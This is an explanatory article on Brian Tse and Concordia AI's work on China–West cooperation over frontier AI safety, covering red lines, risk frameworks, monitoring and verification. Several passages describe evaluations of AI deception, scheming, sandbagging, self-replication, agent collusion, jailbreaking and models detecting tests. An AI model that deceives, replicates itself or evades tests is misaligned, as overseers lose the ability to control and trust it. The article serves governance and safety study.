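# Brian Tse of Concordia AI on international cooperation over frontier AI safety

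## Brian Tse, Concordia AI and the 2019 talk on cooperation between China and the West

Brian Tse (谢旻希) is the founder and chief executive of Concordia AI (安远AI), a social enterprise in Beijing that works on AI safety and governance. Since 2019 he has argued that China and Western countries share an interest in preventing the worst outcomes of advanced AI, and that they can act on that interest even while they compete. He worked with American AI organisations before he founded Concordia AI, which now advises Chinese laboratories and officials.

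### Career

Tse worked as an investment banker at J.P. Morgan before he moved to AI, according to SCAI's *Brian TSE* (2025), a biography for a Singapore conference on AI. In *Chinese AI*, an October 2025 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he said he started in the field about ten years earlier, at Tsinghua University in Beijing and a company making deep-learning hardware. The Go-playing program AlphaGo had just attracted attention, and he found the questions of governance more interesting than the program itself.

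He then went to Britain as a policy affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group that began at Oxford. He was also a senior adviser to the Partnership on AI, a consortium of companies and non-profits that discusses responsible practice. Around 2019 he advised the American company OpenAI on the social effects and release of GPT-2, an early large language model. According to GovAI's short profile, *Brian Tse*, he also wrote the Chinese version of the OpenAI Charter, the company's statement of principles. The boldest proposal in his 2019 talk comes from the Charter.

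Back in Beijing, he worked with the Beijing Academy of AI, a state-backed laboratory, on one of the first sets of AI ethics principles from a Chinese institution. He founded Concordia AI at about the same time.

### Concordia AI

Tse divides the organisation's work into three parts. One is standards and policy, where staff take part in national standard-setting committees and advise government bodies. Another is safety practice inside Chinese laboratories, where the main product so far is a framework for managing severe risks from general-purpose models, written jointly with the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* credits the laboratory with building on the best practice elsewhere, but reports that none of the Chinese companies that signed safety commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul had fulfilled them.

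The rest of Concordia AI's work is international. It hosts forums at large AI conferences in China and Singapore, and its senior programme manager, Kwan Yee Ng, handles its dealings with the United Nations, the AI summits and unofficial dialogues, according to *Kwan Yee Ng*, a profile from AIGI, an Oxford research initiative. Concordia AI also explains China to foreigners through a newsletter and a series of English-language reports on Chinese AI safety.

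Most of what outsiders can establish about Concordia AI's funding comes from the organisation itself. In the conflict-of-interest statement in *The State of AI Safety in China*, Zhou, Ng and Tse (2024) write that no government or political group funds Concordia AI or is affiliated with it. They also disclose consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore, and say that none of this work was related to the report. They don't name the companies or give the amounts.

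Although Concordia AI is independent of state funding, it still has ties to the state. The same report mentions a post as deputy chief expert on the safety committee of the AI Industry Alliance of China, which four central government departments oversee. An organisation in that position sees things that foreign analysts do not, but it also has something to lose by criticising its hosts. Both facts matter when Concordia AI is the source for a claim about Chinese policy.

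### Frontier AI, loss of control and the channels of diplomacy

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Zhou, Ng and Tse also include narrow systems with dangerous abilities, such as models for bioengineering. The risk that most distinguishes this debate from older arguments about technology is loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system.

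English speakers distinguish AI safety, which means protecting against harm that an AI system causes, from AI security, which means protecting the system against attack. The Chinese term 人工智能安全 covers both, so a Chinese document on the subject may be about rogue AI, stolen data or forbidden content, and readers can tell which only from the details.

Diplomats sort talks by who attends. Track 1 talks are between governments, Track 1.5 talks mix officials with outside experts, and Track 2 talks involve only non-officials. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) summarised a Track 1.5 dialogue in Beijing in August 2026, where the Asia Society met Chinese agencies and think tanks.

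In May 2024, American and Chinese envoys met in Geneva for their first official dialogue on AI. At the same time, well-connected experts from the two countries were meeting privately in Thailand, as DefenseScoop reported in *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024). The official talks then stopped for two years. In Beijing in May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to resume them, as Wagner and Lindblad describe in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026).

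A series of international AI summits has run alongside these bilateral talks. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and South Korea, France and India have hosted since. Henshall (2023), in *Why China’s Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*, recounts that former prime minister Liz Truss criticised Rishi Sunak for inviting China, and Sunak replied that no serious strategy could leave out a leading AI power. China and the United States both signed the resulting declaration, which affirmed the risks of AI and committed its 29 signatories to cooperate on them. Tse also attended and distributed his organisation's first report.

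### The 2019 talk

Tse gave his talk "Sino-Western cooperation in AI safety" to an effective altruism audience in 2019, before any of these summits existed. He began by noting that no nuclear weapon had been used in war for seven decades and that there had been no smallpox for almost four. He argued that countries had achieved this together, often while they were rivals. He therefore rejected the choice between cooperation and competition, and used the political scientist Joseph Nye's phrase "cooperative rivalry" for the mixture he had in mind. The body of the talk covers accidents, misuse and racing in turn.

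Tse's example of an accident was the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices collapsed within minutes, partly because of high-frequency trading algorithms, and the shock spread to markets abroad. He cited the Center of Excellence on Nuclear Security in Beijing as a precedent for cooperation. The American and Chinese governments both fund the center, and specialists exchange technical information there to reduce the risk of accidents. He was also encouraged that the Chinese search company Baidu had joined the Partnership on AI in 2018 and cited safety as a major motive.

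His recommendations were modest. He proposed that researchers attend one another's safety workshops, that laboratories measure the safety of their systems on shared benchmarks, and that bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization write technical standards for reliability.

Progress since then has been mixed. Baidu left the Partnership in 2020. Partnership on AI has since announced that Concordia AI joined, but Concordia AI is a small advisory group and, unlike Baidu, has no systems of its own to make safer. There has been more progress on standards. Zhou, Ng and Tse report that in April 2024 the World Digital Technology Academy, a non-governmental body, published two standards for testing the security of generative AI. Staff from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft, Baidu, Tencent and Ant Group worked on them together. One of the standards includes tests for "excessive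 agency", when a system takes actions nobody intended. This is close to what Tse had asked for, although companies can choose to ignore the standards.

Tse's example of misuse was GPT-2, which OpenAI at first declined to release in full for fear that people would use it to impersonate others or write fake news. Since a malicious user could be anywhere, caution in one country would not be enough. As a precedent for cooperation, he cited FIRST, an international network of security teams that share information about computer attacks, founded after a worm struck in 1989. He counted ten American and eight Chinese members. He proposed that laboratories in China and abroad begin with common publication norms, meaning agreed rules for when to withhold research.

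Both the example and the precedent were soon out of date. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November 2019. FIRST had suspended the Chinese company Huawei that September because of American export rules, so rivalry affected the very network Tse had chosen to show that cooperation could survive it. Common publication norms did not follow either, and leading Chinese developers came to publish their models' weights for anyone to download instead of withholding them. There are recent signs of movement, though. In September 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter covered a staged release of the Chinese model GLM-5.3, the approach that OpenAI had tried with GPT-2.

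**Racing.** Tse's third worry was that developers under competitive pressure would cut corners. He cited the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Its sensors had detected the victim in time, but engineers had switched off the emergency braking because, in Tse's account, they feared that its jumpiness would make them look bad beside their competitors. (Uber told investigators that the setting reduced erratic driving, so the competitive motive is an interpretation.)

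The precedent this time was China's 1964 promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Tse saw the weakness in his analogy. A nuclear detonation is unmistakable, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology, and he did not know how one state could specify, let alone verify, that another had refrained from using some part of it.

Tse thought common knowledge of the danger could be built sooner, with each side knowing that racing is hazardous and knowing that the other knows it. As evidence that this was growing in China, he quoted Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, who had said that Chinese technologists and policymakers agreed AI posed a threat to humankind. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) lists Fu among the prominent figures in CnAISDA, China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, and in February 2026 she urged cooperation on catastrophic risks at the Munich Security Conference.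 Tse also stressed the Beijing AI Principles of 2019, which called for avoiding a malicious AI race. These are probably the principles he had helped to write.

Tse made three recommendations against racing, each more ambitious than the last. More people from both sides should join discussions like the one that produced the Asilomar AI Principles, a 2017 list that many researchers signed. Laboratories should do safety research together across borders. Finally, leading laboratories should consider adopting the OpenAI Charter's promise to stop competing with and start assisting a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work) before OpenAI does.

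The promise is attractive because it removes the reason to hurry when hurrying is most dangerous. It is difficult to apply because the laboratory that is behind has to judge whether the leader is "value-aligned", and an American company and a Chinese one are especially likely to disagree about that. Even if they agreed, their governments might not let one share its expertise with the other. No other leading developer publicly adopted the promise in the years after the talk. Joint work among scientists has fared better. In October 2023, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao and several Chinese colleagues joined Western researchers in publishing a paper that called for tighter regulation of advanced AI.

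### Why rivals might cooperate

In the questions after the talk, the moderator, Nathan Labenz, asked about the poor relations between Washington and Beijing. Tse conceded that they were worrying, but said he was looking five, ten or even twenty years ahead. He then gave a one-sentence argument from game theory that parties are more likely to cooperate when they stand to share both enormous gains and serious losses. He left out the details, which matter a good deal.

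Suppose two countries, A and B, each choose to develop AI carefully or to race. The numbers below are invented for illustration, with A's payoff first.

| | No shared loss | Both lose 2 if anyone races | Both lose 2 for each country that races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| A careful, B races | 1, 4 | −1, 2 | −1, 2 |
| A races, B careful | 4, 1 | 2, −1 | 2, −1 |
| Both race | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | −2, −2 |
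| Best choice | Race, whatever the other does | Be careful only if the other will be | Be careful, whatever the other does |

Without a shared loss, this is the prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both end up with 2 when they could have had 3. Tse's sentence is true in the right-hand column, where each additional racer makes things so much worse for everyone that a country does better by being careful even if its rival races.

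The middle column is arguably the closest to loss of control, since a single reckless project might be enough to cause the disaster. Mutual care is now stable, but so is mutual racing. A country that abandons mutual care gets 2 instead of 3, and one that holds back while the other races gets −1 instead of 0. Shared danger therefore makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Each government also needs reason to believe that the other is holding back, so Tse is right to stress common knowledge, and the verification problem he left open is a serious one.

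The outcome also depends on how large leaders believe the expected loss from racing is. With these payoffs, a country gains 1 by racing alone (4 instead of 3), so the expected loss must exceed 1 before both countries can remain careful. If a disaster would reduce a country's payoff by 40 and leaders think racing makes it five percentage points more likely, the expected loss is 2 and both countries can remain careful. If leaders think racing makes it only one percentage point more likely, the expected loss is 0.4 and they race.

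Two specialists whom Henshall interviewed in 2023 disagreed about which situation is closer to the real one. Robert Trager of Oxford pointed to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which Washington and Moscow both backed despite their poor relations. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security cited American diplomats' complaints that China subordinates common interests, such as climate and space debris, to its wider manoeuvring against the United States. If Drexel is right, China sees an advantage in withholding cooperation, and the shared loss would have to be even larger to outweigh it.

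Events since then partly support each of them. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) attributes the survival of its own Track 2 dialogue with Chinese experts to mutual interest rather than mutual trust, as Tse's reasoning would predict. But the official channel between the two governments stood idle from 2024 to 2026, even as AI systems became much more powerful and the stakes rose.

### What the talk set aside

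Tse said that industrial espionage, civil-military fusion (China's policy of joining civilian and military technology) and civil liberties were complications that each deserved separate treatment, and he did not discuss them. That was reasonable in a short talk, but the first two bear directly on his proposals, because exchanging technical information about safety can also reveal how to build a more dangerous system. *Topics for Track IIs*, a paper by the American think tank IAPS, treats this as a possible risk of even unofficial talks. On civil liberties, the researcher Sihao Huang told Henshall that China uses advanced computer vision for surveillance at home, which may conflict with the values it endorses in international agreements.

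An audience member asked whether anything could be done without the Communist Party's approval. Tse objected to the assumption that government involvement is bad. If Tsinghua University organised an AI safety conference with official backing, he said, researchers could still work together there. He also recalled the Chinese scientist who had edited the genes of human babies. Hundreds of Chinese researchers condemned him in an open letter, and the government then began working on better rules.

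This is a reasonable defence of working with officials, but it does not answer the harder half of the question, which was what happens when they object. Tse had said earlier in the session he placed hope in laboratories, universities and civil society as well as governments. By 2025 he was describing technology and policy circles in Chinese cities as "quite intertwined", which suggests that cooperation between laboratories depends on official tolerance more than he acknowledged in the 2019 talk.

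Tse's 2019 view of Chinese capabilities is out of date. He judged China "nowhere near" the United States overall, and described its AI companies as interested in products and near-term profit. He said American research teams typically had two scientists for each engineer, and Chinese teams the reverse. He also mentioned that a director of Tencent's AI laboratory who was curious about AGI had left for a university. China is now a serious contestant in the race that Tse asked his audience to imagine. Xiao (2026), in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* (roughly, "China and the US should jointly advance AI safety"), notes that the chief executive of DeepSeek and a co-founder of Z.ai, two leading Chinese developers, now talk openly about AGI.

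## Red lines, testing and emergency response: the proposal from the 2024 Seoul summit onward

By 2024 Tse had moved from the workshops and shared benchmarks of his 2019 talk to a single plan for governments. He presented it to ministers that May at the AI Seoul Summit, where Concordia AI was one of ten academic and civil society organisations invited. Concordia AI published his short remarks in full, and much of its technical work since then has been an attempt to build parts of the plan.

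### The remarks to ministers

Tse began with the interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, an evidence review that governments had commissioned at Bletchley Park. The report describes the future of general-purpose AI as so uncertain that both very good and very bad outcomes are possible, even soon. Tse argued that because the stakes were high and progress might be exponential, governments should apply the precautionary principle, which means guarding against a grave danger before anyone has proved it is real. He concluded that they urgently needed to agree on red lines, meaning risks that the international community may find intolerable.

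The principle is a good reason to start early, but it helps much less in deciding where a line should go, because delaying a useful technology also does harm. Not everyone in Chinese policy circles reasons as Tse does. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* covers a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that AGI could bring loss of control, but ranked the problem as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term. On Tse's reasoning, low near-term likelihood isn't enough reason to rank a risk low if the harm would be enormous and the forecasts are poor.

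The first of the plan's three parts was a set of red lines, which Tse suggested taking from existing texts. The Bletchley Declaration singled out disinformation, cybersecurity and biosecurity. At a recent meeting in Beijing, scientists including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio had agreed on five red lines, two of which were deception and autonomous replication by AI systems. Tse also asked for the scientific report to cover chemistry and other hazardous sciences as well as biology.

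The next pillar was continuous testing for early warning signs. Tse wanted an international network that covered every main centre of AI development, so that someone would notice when a developer anywhere came close to a red line. To show that China could take part, he pointed to a government think tank and two state-backed laboratories that tested models for cybersecurity threats and jailbreaking (tricks that make a model ignore its safety training), and to academic groups that studied model autonomy and misuse in chemistry and biology. The jailbreaking tests were a weaker example, because they measure whether a model's safeguards hold rather than whether the model has a capability that a red line forbids.

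The last pillar was a set of response protocols for when a model crosses a threshold. Authorities might then require more safety research, assurances from the developer and human oversight until the developer had proved the system safe. That is a demanding standard, since nobody yet knows how to prove a frontier model safe. Tse wanted countries to share these protocols where the risk was global, and to give poorer countries extra help to build resilience.

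### The 2025 version

Tse described the same three pillars to The Cognitive Revolution in autumn 2025, but each had grown. The red lines now limited what frontier models can do and how they behave, covering help with weapons of mass destruction, self-replication, and self-improvement that might lead to an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster. Tse objected to an explosion that humanity as a whole could not understand or control, and also to one that other countries could not. Under the second condition, a system that obeyed one government perfectly could still cross the line if no other government could understand or control it. This gives weaker powers an obvious reason to sign such an agreement and the stronger one an obvious reason to refuse.

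He now wanted countries and leading companies to share their most relevant test results with one another under common protocols. In Seoul he had called for a testing network without saying who would see its findings. The response protocols had also become a form of crisis planning, so that governments would not have to improvise a response to a dangerous result while tensions rose.

Tse's best diplomatic precedent was the agreement between the American and Chinese leaders that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons. He thought this human-in-the-loop principle could extend to highly autonomous AI, though he conceded that the agreement was "pretty high level" and that the two countries still had to work out how to apply it. The agreement also restricts how a state uses AI but doesn't limit how capable a model may become.

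Experts have taken up the plan more readily than governments have. In September 2025 The Future Society, the non-profit behind *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), helped launch a campaign asking governments to coordinate on enforceable red lines. It then brought together 76 experts from 16 countries to identify which risks were unacceptable, so the content of the red lines was evidently still undecided. According to Concordia AI, an expert committee of the World Internet Conference, a Chinese-led body, has proposed a UN-centred arrangement with cross-border evaluations, early warning and emergency response. This proposal is very similar to Tse's but does not include red lines.

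### The Framework and its first test results

In July 2025 Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which turns the pillars into a procedure that a single developer can follow. The framework defines a red line as an unacceptable outcome and a yellow line as an early warning indicator of that outcome. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone, and its developer can release it with routine monitoring. In the yellow zone the developer must strengthen safeguards and control deployment. In the red zone the developer must suspend development, deployment or both until it has reduced the risk.

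The assessors draw the lines by asking where people will use the model, who or what could set off the harm, and which abilities the model would need for the harm to happen. The two organisations base their general approach on the "AI-45° Law", a Chinese slogan for the idea that safety should rise in step with capability, like a 45-degree line on a graph.

The companion technical report, Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), applied this scheme to seven kinds of risk. Tse has spoken of "over 20" models. The report lists 18, or 21 configurations if models run both with and without extended reasoning are counted twice. The models came from seven developers, and 13 were open-weight.

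| Domain | What the tests measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Hacking exercises and autonomous attacks | All models green |
| Biological and chemical risks | Laboratory troubleshooting, hazardous knowledge and refusals | Most models possibly yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Shifts in opinion after a dialogue | Most models yellow |
| Deception and scheming | Dishonesty under pressure and deliberate underperformance in tests | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
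| Uncontrolled AI research | Secret pursuit of a goal other than the assigned one | All models green |
| Self-replication | Copying itself to other machines without supervision | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Collusion | Fraud by several AI agents working together | No zone, because the risk does not depend on one model alone |

No model crossed a red line, but the laboratory tested Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini and left out the larger Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, which their developers had already released. Concordia AI ran the biological and chemical tests. Their result was uncertain because a high score for hazardous knowledge doesn't establish that the knowledge would enable someone to make a weapon, and the laboratory said it needed detailed threat modelling before it could say more. It also found that safety scores for cyber offence, persuasion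 and collusion had gradually fallen in newer models, contrary to the goal of the 45-degree slogan.

These results are old by the standards of the field. The February 2026 update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, revises the assessment in five areas and adds 17 harder hacking scenarios and a method for automatically finding and patching vulnerabilities.

### From red line to response: self-replication

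Self-replication is an example of how the procedure is meant to work. The outcome to avoid is an AI system spreading copies of itself beyond human control. As an indicator, Shanghai AI Lab tested whether an AI agent could, without human supervision, set up a complete working replica on other machines, including the model's weights, the application code and the software environment. Some reasoning models did well enough to enter the yellow zone, so their developers should have added safeguards and restricted deployment.

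Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has examined the same danger with a different test. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the five best-performing models in the third quarter of 2025 were good at the early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves onto the machines and keep their access. AISI adds that even a perfect score would not show that a model could replicate in the real world, or that it would try. The two institutes can exchange results, as Tse wants, but neither can easily convert the other's results to its own scale. Sharing will be of limited use until they agree on a common test or run each other's tests.

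The response to a yellow result is a bigger problem. In November 2026 Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI published a companion to the Framework for open-weight models, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). Tse and his colleagues acknowledge that the usual yellow-zone measures are identity checks on users, filters on the model's inputs and outputs, and oversight of where people deploy it. All of these require the developer to run the model on servers it controls. Of the eight reasoning or hybrid reasoning models on Shanghai AI Lab's list, four were open-weight. Anyone could already download them, so a yellow result came too late for these measures.

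Tse and colleagues propose that developers decide how to handle a model's risks before releasing it. Developers should release a yellow-zone model in stages or give access only to approved users, and they should not release a red-zone model at all. Testers should also try to remove the safeguards, because malicious users will. Some methods that make a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge fail after further training on as few as ten unrelated examples. Removing hazardous material from the training data gives longer-lasting protection, although the model can still use such material if a user supplies it. Developers of open-weight models have fewer ways to contain a danger after release, so they should treat a lower level of capability as dangerous.

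This repair is sensible but incomplete. Tse and colleagues keep the red lines for loss of control, yet leave loss of control out of the risks they analyse because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. That evidence may be thin, but they also stress that a developer cannot recall or correct a model once people have downloaded it. This is already close to loss of control, since nobody can switch off every copy, even though whoever runs a particular copy can switch that one off.

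The Framework also remains voluntary. Twelve developers had published their own safety frameworks by late 2025, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) warns that such frameworks will inevitably have shortcomings while standards for managing AI risk are so new. Tse says the Chinese framework resembles the Western ones. Such a resemblance is good for mutual understanding, but it may also mean that the framework shares their weaknesses.

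### The Monitoring Platform

Tse had asked for continuous testing, but a technical report covers only one point in time. In late 2025 Concordia AI launched the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which tracks cyber offence, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks in models from 15 leading developers. The platform uses benchmarks to give each model a capability score and a safety score in each domain. It combines these in a Risk Index, which rises with capability and falls with safety. A model can therefore have a higher Risk Index than its predecessor even if its safeguards are just as good, because it is more capable.

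According to the launch summary, *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, reasoning models were far more capable than other models but about equally safe. Over a year, the highest Risk Index on record rose by 31% for cyber offence, 38% for biological risk, 17% for chemical risk and 50% for loss of control. This record can never fall, because it tracks the riskiest model to date rather than the typical one. Trends differed considerably between companies. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models stayed at low risk throughout, while the risk from DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax models rose and then fell in every domain except loss of control. Loss-of-control risk rose sharply for xAI's Grok, as did biological risk for Tencent's Hunyuan.

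The underlying scores are easier to interpret than the index. The best result on CyBench, a set of hacking exercises, rose from 25 to 40 in a year. Four models were better than human experts at troubleshooting biological protocols. On one test of harmful biological requests, only 15% of models refused more than 80% of the requests, and 35% refused less than 20%.

To assess the risk of loss of control, Concordia AI relied partly on MASK, an honesty test on which only four models scored above 80 and 30% scored below 50. It reasons that a dishonest model might misrepresent its abilities or intentions. Dishonesty is a plausible warning sign, but it is only indirect evidence about loss of control, and a model could be honest in the test and still resist correction elsewhere.

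In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that the trends had diverged, with safeguards against misuse improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. One likely reason is that developers can train a model to refuse requests about pathogens and then check whether it does, but loss of control has no comparably simple behaviour to train or check. In August 2026 Concordia AI reported that the indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. It had launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July, so a change of method may account for part of the rise. Even so, the finding is awkward for Tse's plan, because the platform has given the early warning it was built to give and no international protocol sets out who must do what next.

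### Sabotage as a deterrent, and the problem of verification

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a rival plan for keeping the peace between AI powers without any agreement. Under "mutual assured AI malfunction", named by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers, each state deters the others from a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage their AI projects.

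Tse told The Cognitive Revolution that he liked the admission that dominance by one superpower is a bad goal, but he had two objections. Nuclear deterrence works, he said, because other countries can detect a missile launch or a nuclear test, whereas a bid for superintelligence has no such observable red line. He mentioned a well-known graph of the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, which was then doubling about every seven months, and asked which point on it would count as an intelligence explosion. American AI leaders were already talking about AGI by 2027 while Washington restricted chip exports. That could look to Beijing like a race for monopoly, which raises the question of whether it would justify an attack.

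He also objected that the policy invites escalation. A government that adopted it would be declaring itself ready to go to war over a data centre, which may be among its rival's most valuable national assets, and nobody could predict what would follow.

The argument for vague thresholds is weaker for AI than for territory or troops. A defender might say that deterrence has often worked with such thresholds, since a rival that doesn't know where the line is may stay well back from it. But companies improve their models all the time for ordinary commercial reasons, so there is no obvious point at which to stop.

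Tse's demand for an observable line is also a problem for his own proposal. "Self-improvement that others can no longer control" is no easier to observe than a bid for superintelligence. The thresholds for open-weight models are even harder to observe, because Tse and colleagues make them depend on how well a society could withstand the harm. The same model might then be acceptable in a country with strong cyber defences and unacceptable in one without them, and two governments could agree on every test score but disagree about whether a violation had occurred.

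Tse has a partial defence. Under his plan a false alarm leads to more tests or a delayed release, while under a policy of sabotage it could start a war. Vague lines are tolerable when mistakes do little harm, and yellow lines allow the parties to respond in stages. The defence fails at the red line, where a country must halt a valuable project. It will want to know that its rival has halted too, because halting alone would leave it in the worst strategic position.

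Some red lines are easier to verify than others. Testers can determine whether an agent copied itself to another machine during an agreed test, so negotiators would do better to start with self-replication than with an intelligence explosion. They would also need access to the models. Tse and colleagues point out that ordinary tests, in which the tester sees only questions and answers, can show only that a model's worst behaviour is at least as bad as what the test reveals, and that a proper audit requires the weights and internal states. They add that frontier models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so a good result may not predict behaviour outside the test.

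American testers can already examine Chinese open-weight models in this way, and Tse told The Cognitive Revolution that such openness should build trust. Chinese testers have no equivalent access to closed American models, so full verification would require more of American companies. They would have to expose their most valuable secrets, perhaps to a neutral body working in a secure facility. The technology for this is unfinished, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists secure evaluation infrastructure as a research topic.

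Openness also reveals only what a developer has released. When the podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, asked what either country might be doing in secret, Tse could not rule out a hidden model. Evidence would have to come from the hardware, such as records of chips and electricity use at large data centres, checked by inspectors. His three pillars do not include such checks. Labenz then asked for an arrangement that would be stable even if the two governments still distrusted each other, and Tse answered with the pillars. But exchanging test results is useful only if each side believes the results it receives, so the plan needs a form of verification that he has not yet proposed.

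### Concordia AI as a judge of its partners

Concordia AI would bring relevant experience to such a testing network if governments wanted a Chinese organisation to take part. However, it also advises the laboratories whose models it would judge, and it does not name its consulting clients.

Five of the open-weight framework's eight contributors work for Concordia AI and three work for Z.AI. Tse and colleagues present the release of Z.AI's model GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice, saying that vetted security partners evaluated it before the company published the weights. The release may well have been careful, but their source is a statement that Z.AI posted on social media, and the company also helped write the framework. In the earlier technical report, Shanghai AI Lab avoided the most direct conflict of interest by testing none of its own models, so the report contains no information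 about them.

The platform's results are better evidence of Concordia AI's independence. American models had the steadiest safety record, and a Tencent model showed a steep rise in biological risk. Concordia AI has also published DeepSeek's low refusal rates. A Beijing organisation that wanted to please its hosts would be unlikely to publish such findings. But publishing them is easier than telling a partner to cancel a release, and only telling a partner to cancel would test whether Concordia AI could enforce a red line.

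Western evaluation has similar problems. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found that outside reviews of AI companies were far from independent. The institute, an American non-profit, has a panel of outside experts grade the companies, most recently in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The grades cover safety practices in general, so they cannot replace technical tests.

The more practical safeguard is for others to repeat Concordia AI's work. Anyone with enough computing power can rerun its tests on open-weight models. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, also offers separate results on 17 benchmarks in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It keeps its questions private so that developers cannot train on them, as they could with the well-known public benchmarks on Concordia AI's platform. If the two trackers ranked the same models very differently, outsiders would have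 a reason to look for bias or a faulty test. For closed models, they would still depend on the access developers chose to give.

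## The argument that China takes AI safety seriously: the Time op-ed and the State of AI Safety in China reports

Tse's plan depends on the Chinese government wanting to join, and many Americans doubt that it would. In his 2025 Time op-ed, *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.*, Tse summarized their view as "China doesn't care about AI safety—so why should we?" He called this reasoning wrong, and also dangerous because it gave Washington an excuse for a race to the bottom.

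### The argument and Tse's reply

Tse disputes the argument that the United States shouldn't regulate AI because China doesn't prioritise AI safety. According to this argument, regulation would slow American developers while their Chinese rivals carried on, and the United States would fall behind, which would be more dangerous than racing recklessly.

Most of Tse's evidence is against the claim that China doesn't take AI safety seriously. He responds to the claim that regulation slows development by citing Ding Xuexiang, the vice premier in charge of science and technology, who said at Davos in January 2025 that a driver who can't rely on the brakes can't accelerate with confidence. He responds to the claim that falling behind is the greater danger by arguing that some disasters, such as a biological attack planned with AI, would cross borders no matter who built the model.

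Ding's metaphor works well for failures that put customers off, such as a chatbot that leaks data or invents medical advice, but less well for catastrophic risks. Testing a model for knowledge of pathogens can delay its release, and few customers will pay more for that testing. On The Cognitive Revolution, Labenz raised the smaller example of a filter that slows a chatbot by checking each answer before the user sees it.

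How much the claim about China matters depends on the two countries' incentives. If each would be careful only when it expected the other to be, then whether American restraint makes sense depends on what Americans believe China would do. They would have to believe that China would hold back a valuable model, not just that its leaders worry about AI, because a government can worry about AI and still race to build it. Tse offers good evidence that China's leaders are worried, but much weaker evidence that they would hold back.

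### Signals from the leadership

In April 2025 Xi Jinping chaired a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Communist Party's top 24 or so officials, and warned of "unprecedented" risks. Tse told The Cognitive Revolution that this matters more than a White House meeting might, because local officials, investors and companies study the published summary to learn what the leadership wants, and a priority can last for many years. He also found the summary more detailed on safety than earlier statements, because it separated monitoring, early warning and emergency response. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, interprets Xi's words as a call to prevent incidents as well as respond to them.

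Zheng Nanning, the scientist who briefed the Politburo session, later warned publicly about loss of control, according to Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap*. He quite possibly raised it at the session too. The published summary doesn't settle whether he did, since monitoring and early warning would suit a campaign against deepfakes equally well, and most of the text was about self-reliance and practical applications.

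The February 2025 version of China's National Emergency Response Plan lists AI alongside cyberattacks, epidemics and natural disasters. Tse reasonably infers that Beijing no longer treats AI as merely a matter of content control. But the plan requires officials to prepare for an AI emergency without specifying which kind, and the follow-up has been disappointing. Concordia AI's own newsletter, *AI Safety in China #23*, found that later emergency guidelines from TC260, the national committee that writes AI security standards, barely mentioned frontier risks. It also found that a new AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law added no duties for companies.

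Tse cites air pollution as a Chinese priority that did change behaviour. Beijing's air improved after the central government added environmental targets to the assessments that decide local officials' careers. Labenz asked whether mayors or governors were doing anything comparable for AI safety. Tse mentioned test zones for self-driving cars and a Shanghai consortium working on labels for AI-generated content. Both are useful, but neither has much to do with catastrophic risk, and he named no official whose promotion depends on reducing it.

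### How a public chatbot gets approved

China's rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a company to register a chatbot before offering it to the public. Tse says the process looks like a licensing regime. The developer tests the model for the 31 risks in a national standard and files the results with the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The developer also gives officials test accounts to try the model, and retrains it where they object until they are satisfied. By October 2025 companies had filed more than 500 systems and versions. The list of registered models is public.

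Tse said on the podcast that at least 96% of a model's answers must be acceptable, and Labenz was surprised that a censor would tolerate a 4% failure rate. TC260's *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service* (2024) is looser than Tse described, as it applies the 96% threshold to training data rather than answers.

| What the developer checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
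| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
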